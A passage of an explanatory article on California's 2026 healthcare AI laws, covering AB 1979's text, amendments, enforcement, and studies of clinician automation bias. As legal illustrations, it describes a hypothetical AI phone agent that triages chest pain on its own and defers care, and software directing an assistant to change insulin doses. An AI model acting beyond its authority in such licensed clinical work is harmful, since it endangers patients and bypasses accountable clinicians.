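# California's three healthcare AI laws of September 2026 (AB 1979, SB 503 and SB 947)

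## What Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, and what the law already required

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine and at work. Assembly Bill (AB) 1979 keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals and brings some health chatbots under the state's medical privacy law. Senate Bill (SB) 503 addresses bias in software that helps clinicians diagnose and treat patients. SB 947 requires human review when an employer relies on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. The same day, Newsom vetoed two related bills, one to protect health workers who decide not to follow an AI system's output and one to limit AI in psychotherapy.

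| Bill | Subject | Outcome | Chapter (2026) | Operative date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Clinicians' judgment; privacy of health chatbot users | Signed | 854 | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 503 | Bias in clinical AI | Signed | 857 | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 947 | Human review of discipline and dismissal, in every industry | Signed | 859 | July 1, 2027 |
| AB 2575 | Retaliation against health workers over AI advice; liability for harm | Vetoed | none | none |
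| SB 903 | AI in psychotherapy | Vetoed | none | none |

Lawyers call a California bill "chaptered" once it becomes law and receives a chapter number in the year's statutes. Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, a physician, wrote SB 503, and Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 947. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial* (2026) described SB 947 as part of a package sponsored by organized labor.

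The description of these three laws as healthcare laws comes from Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a client alert of October 19 that called them "healthcare-related" and discussed them alongside the two vetoed bills. The firm acknowledges in the alert that SB 947 is not specific to healthcare, and the law covers employers generally. The Governor of California's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lists the rule on firing and discipline under a heading about protecting workers, and the two clinical laws under another about doctors making the final call. Employment lawyers grouped SB 947 with laws on workplace surveillance and layoffs caused by automation in the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, which leaves out medicine.

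Grouping the laws still makes practical sense for a hospital, which is a large employer as well as a place of care. For *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, a story on the news site CalMatters, Johnson (2026) spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' phone calls at the health system Kaiser Permanente. Software there scores her empathy, and she has struggled with it because her voice is hoarse. The two clinical laws do not cover such a score, because it concerns an employee and has no bearing on any patient's diagnosis. SB 947 would apply if Kaiser relied on the score to discipline her.

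### The last day for action

The legislature had passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on August 31, the last day of its session. Newsom then had 30 days to act, and any bill he neither signed nor vetoed would have become law without his signature, as WilmerHale lawyers explain in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. He could therefore block AB 2575 and SB 903 only by vetoing them.

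These two decisions were among many that year, when Newsom signed 1,040 bills and vetoed 120, according to KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term*. Chris Micheli, who teaches at the McGeorge School of Law, told CBS News that 63 percent of bills introduced in the session had reached the governor's desk, compared with an average of about 45 percent over three decades (*Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit*, 2026).

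The AI announcement of September 30 covered 13 bills. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, took that count from the governor's office, and TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) repeated it. The bills include rules on digital watermarks and deepfakes, and a law that makes companies selling synthetic genes verify their customers. Newsom had signed other AI bills earlier in the month, on children's use of chatbots and on independent audits of AI systems.

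Accounts of the day differ partly because reporters wrote them at different hours. Johnson's story first appeared while the outcome of AB 2575 and SB 903 was still unknown. The local site Lost Coast Outpost reprinted that version on October 1 under its original headline, *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). CalMatters revised the story later that day. The current version reports both vetoes, changes "only some" to "most", and says the unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for. The two they lost concerned health workers. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labor federation, welcomed the signings but told Johnson that work remained "especially to regulate AI in healthcare".

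### What clinical AI does in a hospital

Much of the AI in a hospital runs inside the electronic record, where patients never see it. A typical example is a deterioration score, which estimates how likely a patient on an ordinary ward is to need intensive care, or to die, within the coming hours. Engineers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The record system then feeds the model each new blood pressure, laboratory result and nursing observation, and the model recalculates the score. When the score crosses a threshold, a nurse or a rapid response team receives an alert and someone goes to the bedside. A high score does not identify the cause, which may be an infection, a hidden bleed or a badly attached sensor. The hospital also has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more patients in trouble but also causes more false alarms.

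Developers build an imaging reader by training a neural network on scans that radiologists have already labelled, until it can mark similar findings in new scans. One common product checks CT scans of the head for signs of bleeding within minutes of the scan and moves suspicious cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, but in a different order, so a patient with a bleed may not have to wait behind a dozen routine cases.

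Tools that draft notes are newer and use the same kind of language model as a general chatbot. With the patient's agreement, a phone or microphone records the visit, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and the model condenses the transcript into a clinical note. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it. If the clinician misses a mistake, such as a drug listed as current that the patient stopped taking last year, the mistake enters the record and may mislead the next clinician who reads it.

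AB 1979 and SB 503 both regulate clinical decision support systems, which are AI systems whose output aids clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. The deterioration score and the imaging reader easily fit this definition. A tool that only writes down what doctor and patient said probably does not, but the same product may fit once it begins to suggest a diagnosis.

Such software is already common. The federal office for health information technology reported in 2025 that 71 percent of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the United States had used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66 percent the year before. In a survey that the American Medical Association published in February 2025, 66 percent of physicians said they had used some form of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 percent in 2023. Both figures are national, and they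 probably understate present use because they are two years old. The association's question also covered paperwork and translation, and neither survey measured how often a decision about a patient depended on the software's output.

### Human in the loop, licence and scope of practice

Lawmakers and vendors call the safeguard in all these products a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews, or can change, what an automated system proposes before it takes effect. Examples are the nurse who answers the alert and the doctor who edits the draft note.

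A rule that a professional must make the final decision offers more protection when a system issues a recommendation than when it fails to issue one. If a patient is getting worse but the deterioration score stays low, the system alerts nobody, and staff depend on their ordinary rounds to notice. Similarly, a bleed that the imaging software misses keeps its place in the queue, or falls back as flagged cases move ahead of it, and no one has approved that delay. This is one reason it matters that the shared definition covers decisions about timing as well as diagnosis and treatment.

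Licensing determines who that human may be. A professional licence is the state's permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else, and practising medicine in California without one is a crime. The Medical Board of California licenses most physicians, the Board of Registered Nursing licenses registered nurses, and other boards license other professions. These boards can also suspend or revoke licences. Each licence allows a set of acts, called its scope of practice. A registered nurse may assess a patient and give a drug that a physician has ordered, but may not prescribe it under the basic nursing licence. Medical assistants have no licence. They may take a blood pressure or, with training and under supervision, give certain injections, but they may not interpret what they find.

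Independent professional judgment, the central phrase in AB 1979, is a licensed clinician's own decision about a patient, made within their scope of practice. A program can produce something that looks like a diagnosis, but it has no licence for a board to revoke when the diagnosis is wrong. A state that wants to regulate clinical AI through its licensing law therefore has to place the duties on the people and organizations around the program. It also has to address medical assistants who follow a program's instructions, because the judgment may then not come from any licensed person.

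### The laws already in force

California already regulated some uses of AI in healthcare before 2026. AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it first. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a provider review these messages, but the law does not require them to.

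SB 1120, which governs health insurers, took effect on the same day. A health plan may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must base its output on the patient's own circumstances and not on group data alone.

AB 489 took effect on January 1, 2026. California has long barred unlicensed people from using titles such as "M.D.", and AB 489 extends those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI. Neither the advertising for an AI system nor the way it works may imply that a licensed human is giving the care or advice when none is. The licensing boards can enforce the rule.

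California enacted another law, AB 1609, two days before the September 30 signings. It requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose their customer service chatbots and, during business hours, to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes if they ask. Holland & Knight presents it as a prelude to the healthcare laws, but its direct effect on care will be small because it exempts hospitals' communications about providing and managing health services.

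These statutes barely apply to the deterioration score. AB 3030 does not cover it because the score is not a message to a patient. The other two do not cover it because no insurer is deciding on coverage and nobody is presenting the score as a doctor. Malpractice law and the general duties of a licence still bound the clinician who acted on the score, but none of the three AI statutes set rules for a hospital whose own staff consult such a tool at the bedside, or required the tool's maker to disclose anything about it. AB 1979 and SB 503 address that gap. SB 947 instead grew out of a bill on automated management that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

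### Newsom's reasons

In his written statement on the whole package, Newsom said AI "should expand opportunity" and should not harm workers and families. The governor's announcement says patients should be able to trust clinicians to use their training and experience even when AI plays a part, and that the new laws are meant to keep "people, not algorithms, at the center of healthcare decisions". Its summary of the clinical laws omits the privacy rules for health chatbots. It also describes the duty to reduce bias as applying only to developers, though SB 503 also binds the hospitals and practices that use the software.

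Newsom also had political reasons. In February, national union leaders warned that failing to act on AI could hurt his presidential ambitions, and Johnson thought the signings might improve Newsom's chances in a campaign that many expect for 2028. These motives don't make his stated reasons insincere, but they help explain why AB 1979 reached his desk as part of labor's list, alongside bills on layoffs and bathroom surveillance. He still vetoed two bills, which shows that the pressure had limits.

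On September 29, President Donald Trump announced a voluntary accord under which technology executives would police their own AI development. At a news conference the next day, Newsom criticized him for not passing comprehensive federal rules. "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," he said, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reported, and he left open the possibility of calling lawmakers back for a special session. TechRadar connected the remark to Trump's decision to rename the technology "super intelligence", but CBS News' account, which connects it to the lack of federal regulation, fits the words better.

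Newsom also answered the renaming with an executive order that tells state agencies to keep calling the technology artificial intelligence. The order, printed in the Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, creates no enforceable rights and changes nothing for hospitals. Its preamble repeats the complaint in harsher terms, accusing unnamed others of an "impotent and craven failure" to address known risks.

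Newsom objected to the lack of federal rules, and he had not claimed that the states should regulate AI alone. When he signed the AI audit bills earlier in September, he called for "robust, national regulations", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Depending on how Congress and federal agencies write them, national rules could support California's laws or displace them. Newsom will have little say in how the state responds, because his term ends in January 2027, when AB 1979 and SB 503 become operative.

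## How AB 1979 protects clinical judgment and limits AI acting alone

Assembly Member Mia Bonta, who chairs the Assembly's health committee, wrote AB 1979. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill, meaning that it proposed the bill and campaigned for it. The law's rules on clinical decisions are in a new section of the Business and Professions Code, 22758.5. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the enacted text.

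Section 22758.5 imposes a duty that applies when AI advises a clinician, and two bans that apply when AI does a clinician's work by itself or directs unlicensed staff in doing it. The duty is much weaker than the rule Bonta first proposed. The bans are firm, but they cover only work that already requires a licence under another law.

### The duty to preserve judgment

Subdivision (a) applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices, as existing law defines them. A health facility admits people for 24 hours or longer, so the term includes nursing homes and hospices as well as hospitals. A physician's office belongs to a doctor in solo practice, and a group practice has two or more physicians. The subdivision does not cover software developers or insurers, so a company that offers a symptom checker directly to the public has no duties under this section. Older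 laws against unlicensed practice and against passing AI off as a licensed professional still apply to that company.

Whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, each listed organization must take "reasonable steps to ensure" that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment." "Provider" means anyone licensed or certified under the state's healing arts laws, so a ward nurse or a pharmacist has the same protection as a surgeon. The provider must be acting within their scope of practice. A nurse who doubts a program's dosing advice may decline to rely on it and call the physician, but AB 1979 does not authorize her to write a different prescription.

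The section does not list any "reasonable steps" or require an agency to list them. In negligence law, the phrase means roughly what a careful organization would do given the risk and the cost. A hospital might adopt a written policy that staff may depart from the software's advice, and make sure the software lets them close an alert or change a recommended order. It might also train them in the tool's known weaknesses and leave them time to see the patient. Each hospital can choose its own steps, but will find out whether they were enough only if a board or a court examines them.

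The duty also applies to tools regardless of their risk. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to this throughout the legislative process, according to the legislative analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). The objection was stronger against the early drafts, which would have banned low-risk tools along with dangerous ones. A duty to take reasonable steps varies with risk to some extent, because safer tools require fewer precautions.

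### The two bans

Subdivision (b) applies to the same organizations but covers more products. It includes any tool, system or device "that includes artificial intelligence", whether or not it supports a clinical decision. An organization may not use such a product to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct unlicensed personnel" in a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to perform such a function "independently". Subdivision (b) doesn't contain the words "reasonable steps", so a hospital that lets software perform licensed work independently breaks the rule even if it took every precaution.

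For both bans, a hospital has to look up which functions need a licence in the laws governing each profession, because section 22758.5 does not identify them. The clearest case is medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) states that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, and that AI may not do so, "including diagnosing and treating a patient". The ban on independent performance therefore largely restates existing law for doctors' work. It adds a rule expressly for organizations that deploy the software, and that rule also covers nursing, pharmacy and the other licensed professions.

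AB 1979 doesn't clarify whether a task needs a licence when the older laws leave this unclear. Some companies design products for such tasks. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) describes Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents talk to patients on behalf of providers. One agent guides people through starting dialysis, and another gives people with chronic illnesses lifestyle tips tailored to their condition. Nurses and medical assistants often do this work, but it may not require a licence, in which case the ban wouldn't apply.

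The section does not define "independently" either, though much will depend on its meaning. A program that renews prescriptions overnight acts independently even if a doctor reads the list the next morning, while one that only proposes renewals, each of which a doctor opens and signs, does not. A harder case is a program that sends out renewals unless a doctor objects within an hour. A doctor can intervene, but on most nights nobody may look. A licensing board could reasonably say the program acts independently, while the clinic would argue that its doctor had kept control. For federally cleared devices that diagnose on their own, the answer depends partly on federal law.

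### Trainees, scheduling and routine messages

Under one of the section's three exceptions, the bans in subdivision (b) do not prevent a trainee from using an AI tool "as part of a supervised course of study or training program" leading to a licence. Without this exception, a nursing student who followed an AI tutor while assessing a patient might have counted as an unlicensed person under AI direction. The exception applies only within the supervised course, so a medical assistant who attends nursing school in the evenings is not covered during an ordinary paid shift.

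The definition of a clinical decision support system excludes scheduling software, reminders, payment processing, patient education and materials that prepare a patient for a visit. Each exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the system can do the task alone without needing a professional licence, so a vendor cannot avoid the section by calling a diagnostic tool "patient education".

Subdivision (d) exempts a third group of uses from the whole section, namely documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment. Its examples are messages about updates to a health record, reminders, and help for patients who ask to find information. The exception is awkwardly drafted because it covers "automated decision systems", which the section defines as software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human discretion. A message that a test result is ready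 does not assist or replace anyone's discretion. The mismatch dates from June, when the Senate substituted that term for "artificial intelligence". It probably matters little, because a plain reminder needs no licence and aids no clinical decision, so the duty and the bans would not apply to it anyway.

### Four cases

In the first example, a patient's deterioration score crosses its threshold and triggers an alert on a nurse's screen. The score is a clinical decision support system, so the duty applies. The nurse goes to the bedside, finds a loose sensor and closes the alert. Nothing here suggests a violation, since hospital policy left the decision to her and the software let her close the alert. The bans do not apply because she assessed the patient rather than the program.

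The answer would change if every alert set off a fixed series of orders that neither nurse nor doctor could cancel. It is less certain if the nurse may close an alert but must fill in a long form and explain herself to a manager each time. She can still use her judgment, but these requirements may discourage her from doing so. The section does not prohibit a hospital from punishing her for closing the alert. The vetoed AB 2575 would have prohibited this. A pattern of such punishments would still be evidence that the hospital had not taken reasonable steps.

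In the second case, a clinic has an AI agent answer its phone at night, when no clinician is on duty. A man calls about chest pain. The agent asks where it hurts and whether the pain spreads to his arm, tells him it sounds muscular, and books him for Monday. The duty to preserve judgment does little for him because no clinician is involved, so he has to rely on the ban on independent performance. The agent interpreted his symptoms and decided that a possible heart attack could wait. According to the Medical Board's account of existing law, that work requires a licensed person, so the clinic has very probably broken the ban. The exception for helping patients find information would not apply, because it covers only communication that involves no professional judgment.

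A more cautious agent could be lawful. If it tells everyone who mentions chest pain to call 911, or passes every such call to a nurse without assessing it, it applies one fixed instruction to all of those callers. The legal problem arises when the agent decides which callers need help now and which can wait.

In the third case, software at a diabetes clinic analyzes a patient's glucose record and instructs a medical assistant to have him raise his insulin by four units. She passes this on. Choosing a dose is part of prescribing, which a medical assistant may not do, so the clinic has used AI to instruct an unlicensed person in a licensed function. This is true even if the advice was correct and she could have refused to follow it.

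If a physician reviews the recommendation and orders the new dose herself, the software only provides advice, and the assistant passes on the physician's order. The ban also allows AI to manage an assistant's own work. A program may show an assistant which patient to see next or remind her to take a blood pressure, because neither task needs a licence, but it may not guide her through interpreting the reading.

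The last case, an appointment bot, is the easiest as long as the bot only handles appointments. The definition expressly excludes offering free times, moving bookings and sending reminders. Suppose the clinic then adds a feature that asks patients about their symptoms and gives the earliest times to those it rates as most urgent. The bot now makes a recommendation about the timing of care. If a nurse reviews the ratings, the clinic owes her the duty in subdivision (a). If nobody reviews them, the bot resembles the telephone agent, and having bought it as scheduling software is no defence for the clinic.

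### How the duty shrank

Bonta introduced AB 1979 on February 13 as a trivial change to the medical privacy law, a common kind of placeholder for later text. Rules on clinical AI first appeared on March 16, and legislators then rewrote them repeatedly.

| Version (2026) | Main rule on clinical decisions | Enforcement against hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | No AI for any activity requiring professional judgment | Misdemeanor; unfair-competition law |
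| April 9 | No AI to "replace" professional judgment | Same |
| April 23 | No clinical decision based "solely" on AI output; a clinician "exercises" independent judgment when approving one | Same |
| June 17 | As in April, except that the clinician "retains the ability" to exercise judgment | Same |
| July 2 | Reasonable steps so that the clinician retains that ability; AI may not perform licensed functions independently | Health department, under the licensing laws |
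| August 20 (final) | Same, with a narrower definition of clinical decision support | No provision |

The March 19 version of AB 1979 would have been drastic. The Assembly Committee on Health lists the activities it covered: assessing a patient, educating patients and families, handing a patient over to a colleague, and any other documentation or communication that requires professional expertise. Assessing a patient requires judgment even when a computer helps the nurse, so the ban, read literally, would have removed the deterioration score from the ward even if nurses were free to ignore it. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, correctly argued that this version would prohibit tools that doctors already used under their own supervision.

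The committee's amendment of April 9 barred AI only from replacing judgment. A coalition of hospitals, physician groups and health plans objected that "replace" was unclear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill next, and its analysis, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), sets out the substitute that became the April 23 version. That text allowed AI to inform a decision but required the hospital to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving it. The Assembly passed this version on May 21 by 48 to 15, with 17 members not voting.

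On June 17, the Senate replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", so the duty now concerns what clinicians are able to do rather than what they actually do. The July 2 amendment removed the rule against decisions based solely on AI and changed "ensure" to "take reasonable steps to ensure". It also added the ban on AI performing licensed functions independently, which no earlier version had contained in those words. Together, the changes gave hospitals more freedom when a clinician takes part in a decision, while setting a firm limit on AI acting without one.

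The August 20 amendment moved the section out of the Health and Safety Code and rewrote the definition of a clinical decision support system. The earlier definition covered output used to inform decisions about the "provision, timing, or course of patient care", which was broader than the final wording. The amendment also added a list of tasks outside the definition, with patient education that needs no licence as an example. This reversed one of the bill's original aims, because the March version had given patient education as an example of work that AI must not do. The final section still defines "generative artificial intelligence", although its rules no longer use the term.

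### The hospitals' objections and the nurses' case

Two days before the Assembly vote in May, the California Hospital Association, speaking for nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, urged Assembly members to vote against AB 1979 unless its restrictions on clinical AI were removed. Farouk (2026) gave the association's reasons in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*.

He first complained that the bill's definitions were too broad and would cover an alert in Epic's records system, a deterioration score, a discharge summary drafted by a note-taking tool, and a medication recommendation. He argued that limiting the rule to decisions based solely on AI did not help, because the bill defined a clinical decision so widely that almost any use of AI might count. This was a fair reading of the April text, which treated patient education and routine handovers as clinical decisions. The final law no longer defines a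 clinical decision. It still covers the deterioration score and the medication recommendation, but requires much less of hospitals that use them.

The association's second objection was to "ensure". Hospitals would have to guarantee that clinicians exercised independent judgment, which meant, Farouk wrote, "ensuring something that only the individual practitioner can actually do or fail to do". The law often holds hospitals responsible for what their staff do, so what he called a mismatch is not unusual. His argument is stronger on proof, because a hospital can check whether a nurse washed her hands but cannot easily check whether a doctor who agreed with the software had thought about the patient first. Other opponents expected the rule to be expensive for this reason. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), a coalition that included Epic and Kaiser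 Permanente said it would need new audit and documentation processes to prove independent judgment, and would have to redesign or disable many existing tools.

Farouk also saw a conflict with California's Data Exchange Framework, which requires hospitals to share patient records with one another. Hospitals use software to sort incoming records, and he feared they would have to prove that clinicians did not rely on the software alone. This was his weakest point, because a rule about how clinicians reach decisions does not stop hospitals from sending or receiving records, although it might have added paperwork.

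The nurses' association objected to the familiar "human in the loop" safeguard, arguing that it lets AI make the substantive decision and leaves the clinician to sign off. It wanted a "human in command", with the licensed professional remaining the actual decision maker. It also argued that AI lacks accountability because it owes patients no duty and has no licence to lose. The accountability argument supports the two bans well, since both deal with situations in which no licensed person has made the decision, but it is weaker support for a broad ban on advisory tools, where a licensed clinician remains answerable.

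The final text gives the union part of what it asked for. The union's clearest demand was that an AI tool should not replace a clinician in work that requires a licence, and the ban on independent performance comes close to enacting that. But the duty in subdivision (a) does not require the clinician to be the actual decision maker, and an employer can satisfy it with the arrangement that the union called a false promise.

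Some of the published arguments addressed provisions that had already been deleted. The Senate's floor analysis of August 24 includes a letter in which the nurses' association says the bill requires a professional to "independently review and approve" clinical decisions. It also includes an objection from Scripps Health, a San Diego hospital system, to a duty to "ensure" that clinicians do not rely solely on AI. The July amendment had removed both requirements. Anyone who relies on these letters will think the law is stricter than it is. Commenting on the bill's final passage in a National Nurses United press release, Bonta accurately said that professionals "retain the ability to exercise professional judgment".

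The licensing boards either supported the bill cautiously or stayed neutral. In April, staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and clinical social workers, recommended supporting the bill only if it was changed (*Bill Analysis*, 2026). The board voted to support it on May 8. Its staff worried that the bill's ban on replacing "professional judgment", a term it didn't define, might conflict with SB 903, the psychotherapy bill, which allowed therapists some uses of AI with a client's consent. In a later *Bill Analysis* (2026), they concluded that the July amendments appeared to remove the problem. The Board of Psychology also supported the bill. In a *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for the Medical Board's May meeting, that board's staff called the goal "laudable" but recommended no position, and by August the board was neutral.

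Opposition shrank as amendments softened the bill. The later Board of Behavioral Sciences analysis lists 28 opponents, many of which sought amendments rather than rejecting the bill outright. The Senate's August 20 list has nine. It omits the hospital association, the medical association and Kaiser, but still includes Epic, Scripps and AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers and thought the definition of clinical decision support was still too broad. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) now lists AB 1979 as "Passed Neutral as Amended". The Senate approved the bill on August 26 by 29 votes to 9. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the next day by 66 to 10, with 18 more votes in favor than the stricter version received in May.

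### Having the ability to judge and using it

The change from "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise" can decide a case. Suppose a doctor at a busy clinic approves forty AI treatment recommendations in ten minutes without opening a single chart. Under the April version, the clinic would have broken both parts of the rule, because the decisions rested solely on the software and the doctor exercised no judgment. Under the final version, the first question is whether she could have exercised judgment. If she was free to open the charts, reject any recommendation and take as long as she needed, the clinic has probably met its duty even though she didn't use that freedom.

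Suppose the clinic's schedule allowed her only those ten minutes, or fifteen seconds for each patient. She could still judge in the narrow sense that the software had a button for rejecting its advice. But the ability to judge is better read as a practical one, because otherwise the duty would require little more than the button. The wording supports this reading but doesn't settle it, since it refers to judgment "in their care of a patient" and not merely to the power to refuse a recommendation. A clinic that set such a schedule would at least have trouble calling it a reasonable step.

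A duty framed this way has some merit because inspectors can check compliance. They can read a hospital's policies, test whether the software accepts a refusal, and ask how much time staff have. They can't check what a clinician thought, and a rule that required them to would probably lead to forms in which clinicians attest that they had thought about the decision. The final duty covers things hospitals control, which almost completely answers Farouk's second objection.

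The drawback is that the duty offers little protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. As finally written, it deals mostly with employers and software that take decisions away from clinicians, and hardly covers clinicians who can still use their own judgment but don't. Bonta knew of this danger. In her statement supporting the bill, she cited an experiment in which biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and concluded that a human in the loop was "not a panacea".

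Older law partly covers the second problem. According to the Medical Board's analysis, a physician must meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that reasonably prudent physicians would use in similar circumstances, and must examine a patient appropriately before prescribing. The doctor with forty unread charts may well have violated those rules, but her patients would have to rely on a complaint or a lawsuit, probably after someone was harmed.

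### Who can enforce the section

Subdivision (c) first places violations by physicians under the jurisdiction of the Medical Board of California or, for osteopathic doctors, the Osteopathic Medical Board. This provision covers fewer doctors than it appears to, because the duty and the bans bind organizations. A doctor in solo practice is in effect the organization, and so perhaps are the partners who run a group practice, but a doctor on a hospital's staff does not usually decide what software the hospital deploys. The section has no matching provision for nurses or other licensed professionals.

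A violation of section 22758.5 is not automatically "unprofessional conduct", which is a ground for discipline under licensing law. The section does not use that term, and it is in a different division of the code from the laws that govern the healing arts. The Medical Board has jurisdiction over a physician's violation, but to suspend or revoke a licence it would still have to show a ground for discipline under its own statute. It might succeed, particularly where a patient received substandard care.

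If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the appropriate board may also ask a court for an injunction or restraining order to stop it. This remedy suits the two bans, so a board could use it against the clinic whose telephone agent triages chest pain. It does not suit the duty in subdivision (a), because a hospital that pressures its nurses to obey alerts has not practised nursing without a licence. The Medical Board expected its routine enforcement costs to be small but warned of "possible major litigation costs" if it sought an injunction, so a board with a limited budget may hesitate to sue a large hospital system.

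The section sets no penalty of its own for hospitals. Under versions of the bill before July, a hospital would have faced a misdemeanor charge, with a fine of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail for a person convicted, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. The July version relied instead on enforcement by the Department of Public Health, which licenses hospitals, but the August 20 amendment deleted that too. Removing the section from the Health and Safety Code also removed a possible criminal penalty, because violations of the hospital licensing laws in that code are generally crimes. The official digest had warned that the new duties would widen the scope of a crime, but the digest of the final law gives that warning only about the privacy provisions.

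Subdivision (c) preserves the existing powers of licensing boards and enforcement agencies, and a patient harmed by a decision made without proper judgment can still sue for malpractice. The patient's lawyer could cite section 22758.5 as evidence of what a careful hospital should have done.

A public prosecutor might also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice, even if the law that the business broke doesn't mention unfair competition. The hospital would reply that the Senate deliberately removed the clause making a violation unfair competition. The prosecutor would answer that deleting the clause did not forbid the claim. If courts agreed with the prosecutor, hospitals could again face civil penalties. Patients and other private plaintiffs could use the same law only to seek an injunction and the return of money, not damages.

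The Department of Consumer Affairs, which oversees the licensing boards, reported that most healthcare boards expected more complaints because of the bill. They could not estimate how many, because nobody had data on how often such violations occur.

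## What studies show about clinicians checking AI advice

AB 1979 is meant to keep clinicians free to disagree with AI, but this protects patients from bad advice only if clinicians recognize that it is bad. Clinicians can also reject good advice, so a fair test has to count that mistake as well as accepting bad advice.

The harm from automation bias depends on how often the system is wrong and how often clinicians who would have decided correctly follow its wrong advice. Many experiments measure only the second, because the researchers plant the errors themselves. Most also use written cases, in which someone has already examined the patient and collected the relevant facts.

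### Following wrong advice

One of the most direct tests ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model, alongside their usual references. One group received the model's recommendations unchanged. The other group received recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately put errors for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physician's diagnoses and reasoning.

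According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given sound AI advice scored an average of 84.9 percent, while those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. Using the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

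These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the planted errors had an effect only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether AI advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no AI advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 written questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong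 ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of those. They did so 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and harder questions may account for part of the difference. The result is still troubling, because a careful doctor would check an answer by reading the cited source.

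Older experiments found the same weakness. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, a smaller but still large drop.

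*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 randomized study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases. Systematically biased AI recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of why the model reached its answer did not eliminate the effect. Bonta cited a similar result in support of AB 1979.

Automation bias does much less damage when the system is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial of pathologists diagnosing lung disease, in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists went wrong by adopting the AI's error in 12 readings, which is 0.2 percent of the total but one in ten of those where the AI was wrong. To judge its risk from automation bias, a hospital therefore needs to know its product's error rate on its own patients, as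 well as how readily clinicians accept the AI's errors.

### Rejecting good advice

The best evidence on the opposite mistake comes from real patients in Kenya. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and work without a senior doctor at hand. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check what the officer types into the patient's record and comments without being asked. It shows a red alert when the model rates something in the record as wrong or harmful.

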